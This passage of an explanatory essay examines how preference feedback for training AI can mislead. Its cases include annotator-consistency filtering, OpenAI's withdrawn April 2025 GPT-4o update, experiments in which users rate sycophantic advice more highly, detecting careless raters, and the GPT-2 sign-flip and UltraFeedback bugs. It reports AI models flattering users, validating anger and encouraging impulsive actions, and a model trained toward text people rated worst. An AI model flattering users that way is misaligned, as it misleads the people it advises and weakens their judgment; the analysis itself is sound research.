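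The half of annotators with lower ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. If the two halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five people at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, so filtering probably changed the label on closer to 11% of prompts.

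Many of the prompts are borderline, so replacing the full group with any random half would also change some of the labels. Without knowing how many would change anyway, a developer can't tell how much of the 11% comes from inconsistency.

The measure may also penalize careful judgment. Suppose five prompts about child harm range from mild to extreme. One person rates them 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second person's ratings vary far more, but that person may just be distinguishing more carefully between mild and extreme requests. If both people's ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the second person will have the higher inconsistency ratio despite never contradicting themselves.

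This brings back the pluralist objection. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so their filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group. But people with higher ratios gave much lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter would remove many of the more permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues describe these raters' judgments as unstable, but some of these raters may consistently see most of the requests as harmless.

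Repeating identical questions avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to treat different prompts alike. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether either kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Product users also act as annotators when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, and they far outnumber the annotators any vendor could hire. In April 2025, OpenAI used this kind of feedback in an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days.

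OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the updated model had become overly flattering and agreeable because the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data.

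According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the company's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user clicks score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have 10%, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. If clicks have 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The clicks are equally biased in both cases, but they teach the model to flatter only when they have the higher weight.

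OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

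The user trial was a poor check on this kind of error. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and how much people use the product. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in the trial for the same reason it got high rewards in training. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

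OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case shows that an update containing cheap user feedback can make a widely used product worse than the version it replaces, but not that the feedback alone was responsible. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that several changes may have contributed. Neither post reports training the same update without the new signal, which would be needed to isolate its effect. The previous version may also have been trained on user feedback, since the first post describes thumbs-up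 and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models.

### Why users approve of flattery

Experiments provide better evidence that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

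The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up to do one or the other.

| Effect of the supportive response | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
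| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the supportive responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source for advice. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the responses that made people less willing to apologize.

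Whether the ratings are wrong depends on what the developer wants to measure. Users' clicks can be reliable on matters of personal taste, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people asking for advice about a conflict often can't tell whether the advice they got is good. If the developer wants advice that helps people see their own mistakes, users' approval is a biased measure, and collecting more clicks won't remove the bias.

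Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so their experiments show an incentive to flatter but don't measure how much flattery training would produce. They also compared only supportive and critical responses. People might have rated a tactful, neutral response as highly as a flattering one, but the researchers did not test this, partly because people often took neutral responses as approval.

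### Finding careless users

Careless clicking is a separate problem. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions better than hired annotators do, but have no particular reason to give careful feedback. Hidden test questions don't work well for catching careless users, because users choose what to ask.

Cai and Li propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads both should choose the stronger model's response more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each half the time. They describe this as

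P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a user with an η of 0.5 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their past choices, and the developer trains only on labels from users whose estimated η is above a chosen level.

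As with test questions, it takes about 25 comparisons to tell a fully attentive user from a guesser when μ is 70%, and about 100 when μ is 60%. The developer also needs to know μ from another source, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 60% or mostly careless with a μ of 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. But with 30 comparisons, the standard error is about 9 points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference between a μ of 60% and guessing.

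This method would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. A user can read both responses carefully and still choose the more flattering one. If the stronger model also flatters more, that user will seem especially reliable, while someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will seem careless. The method can remove random errors, but it may keep systematic ones and drop people with unusual tastes.

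### Software errors that reverse or corrupt good feedback

Feedback can also do harm when annotators make no mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, so the responses that people rated worst earned the highest rewards. The bug also reversed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the text stayed fluent instead of becoming gibberish.

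The researchers had told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the ratings were reversed in training, and the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. Because the annotators had judged the text accurately, the reversed ratings consistently rewarded what people disliked. This was worse than random ratings, which would have given the model no consistent direction.

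A less obvious error affected UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's ratings used in many of the experiments on flipped and cleaned labels. In late 2023, the data company Argilla noticed that some responses had the highest overall score, 10, even though GPT-4's comments on them were very negative. Anyone who used those scores to build preference pairs could have labeled some of the worst responses as the best.

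Wu writes that corrected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but the bug had not necessarily reversed that many labels. Argilla got its own figure of about 50% by comparing the overall scores with an average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Much of the difference could therefore come from changing how the scores were calculated, especially when two responses were nearly equal.

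Argilla found the bug by sorting the responses by score and reading those at the top. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily have missed it, because test pairs built from the same scores would contain the same errors. The sign error was obvious to anyone who read the model's output, but models trained on the faulty UltraFeedback scores still worked well enough that people used them. Less visible errors may never be found, so we can't tell from the few that developers have disclosed how often feedback makes a model worse.
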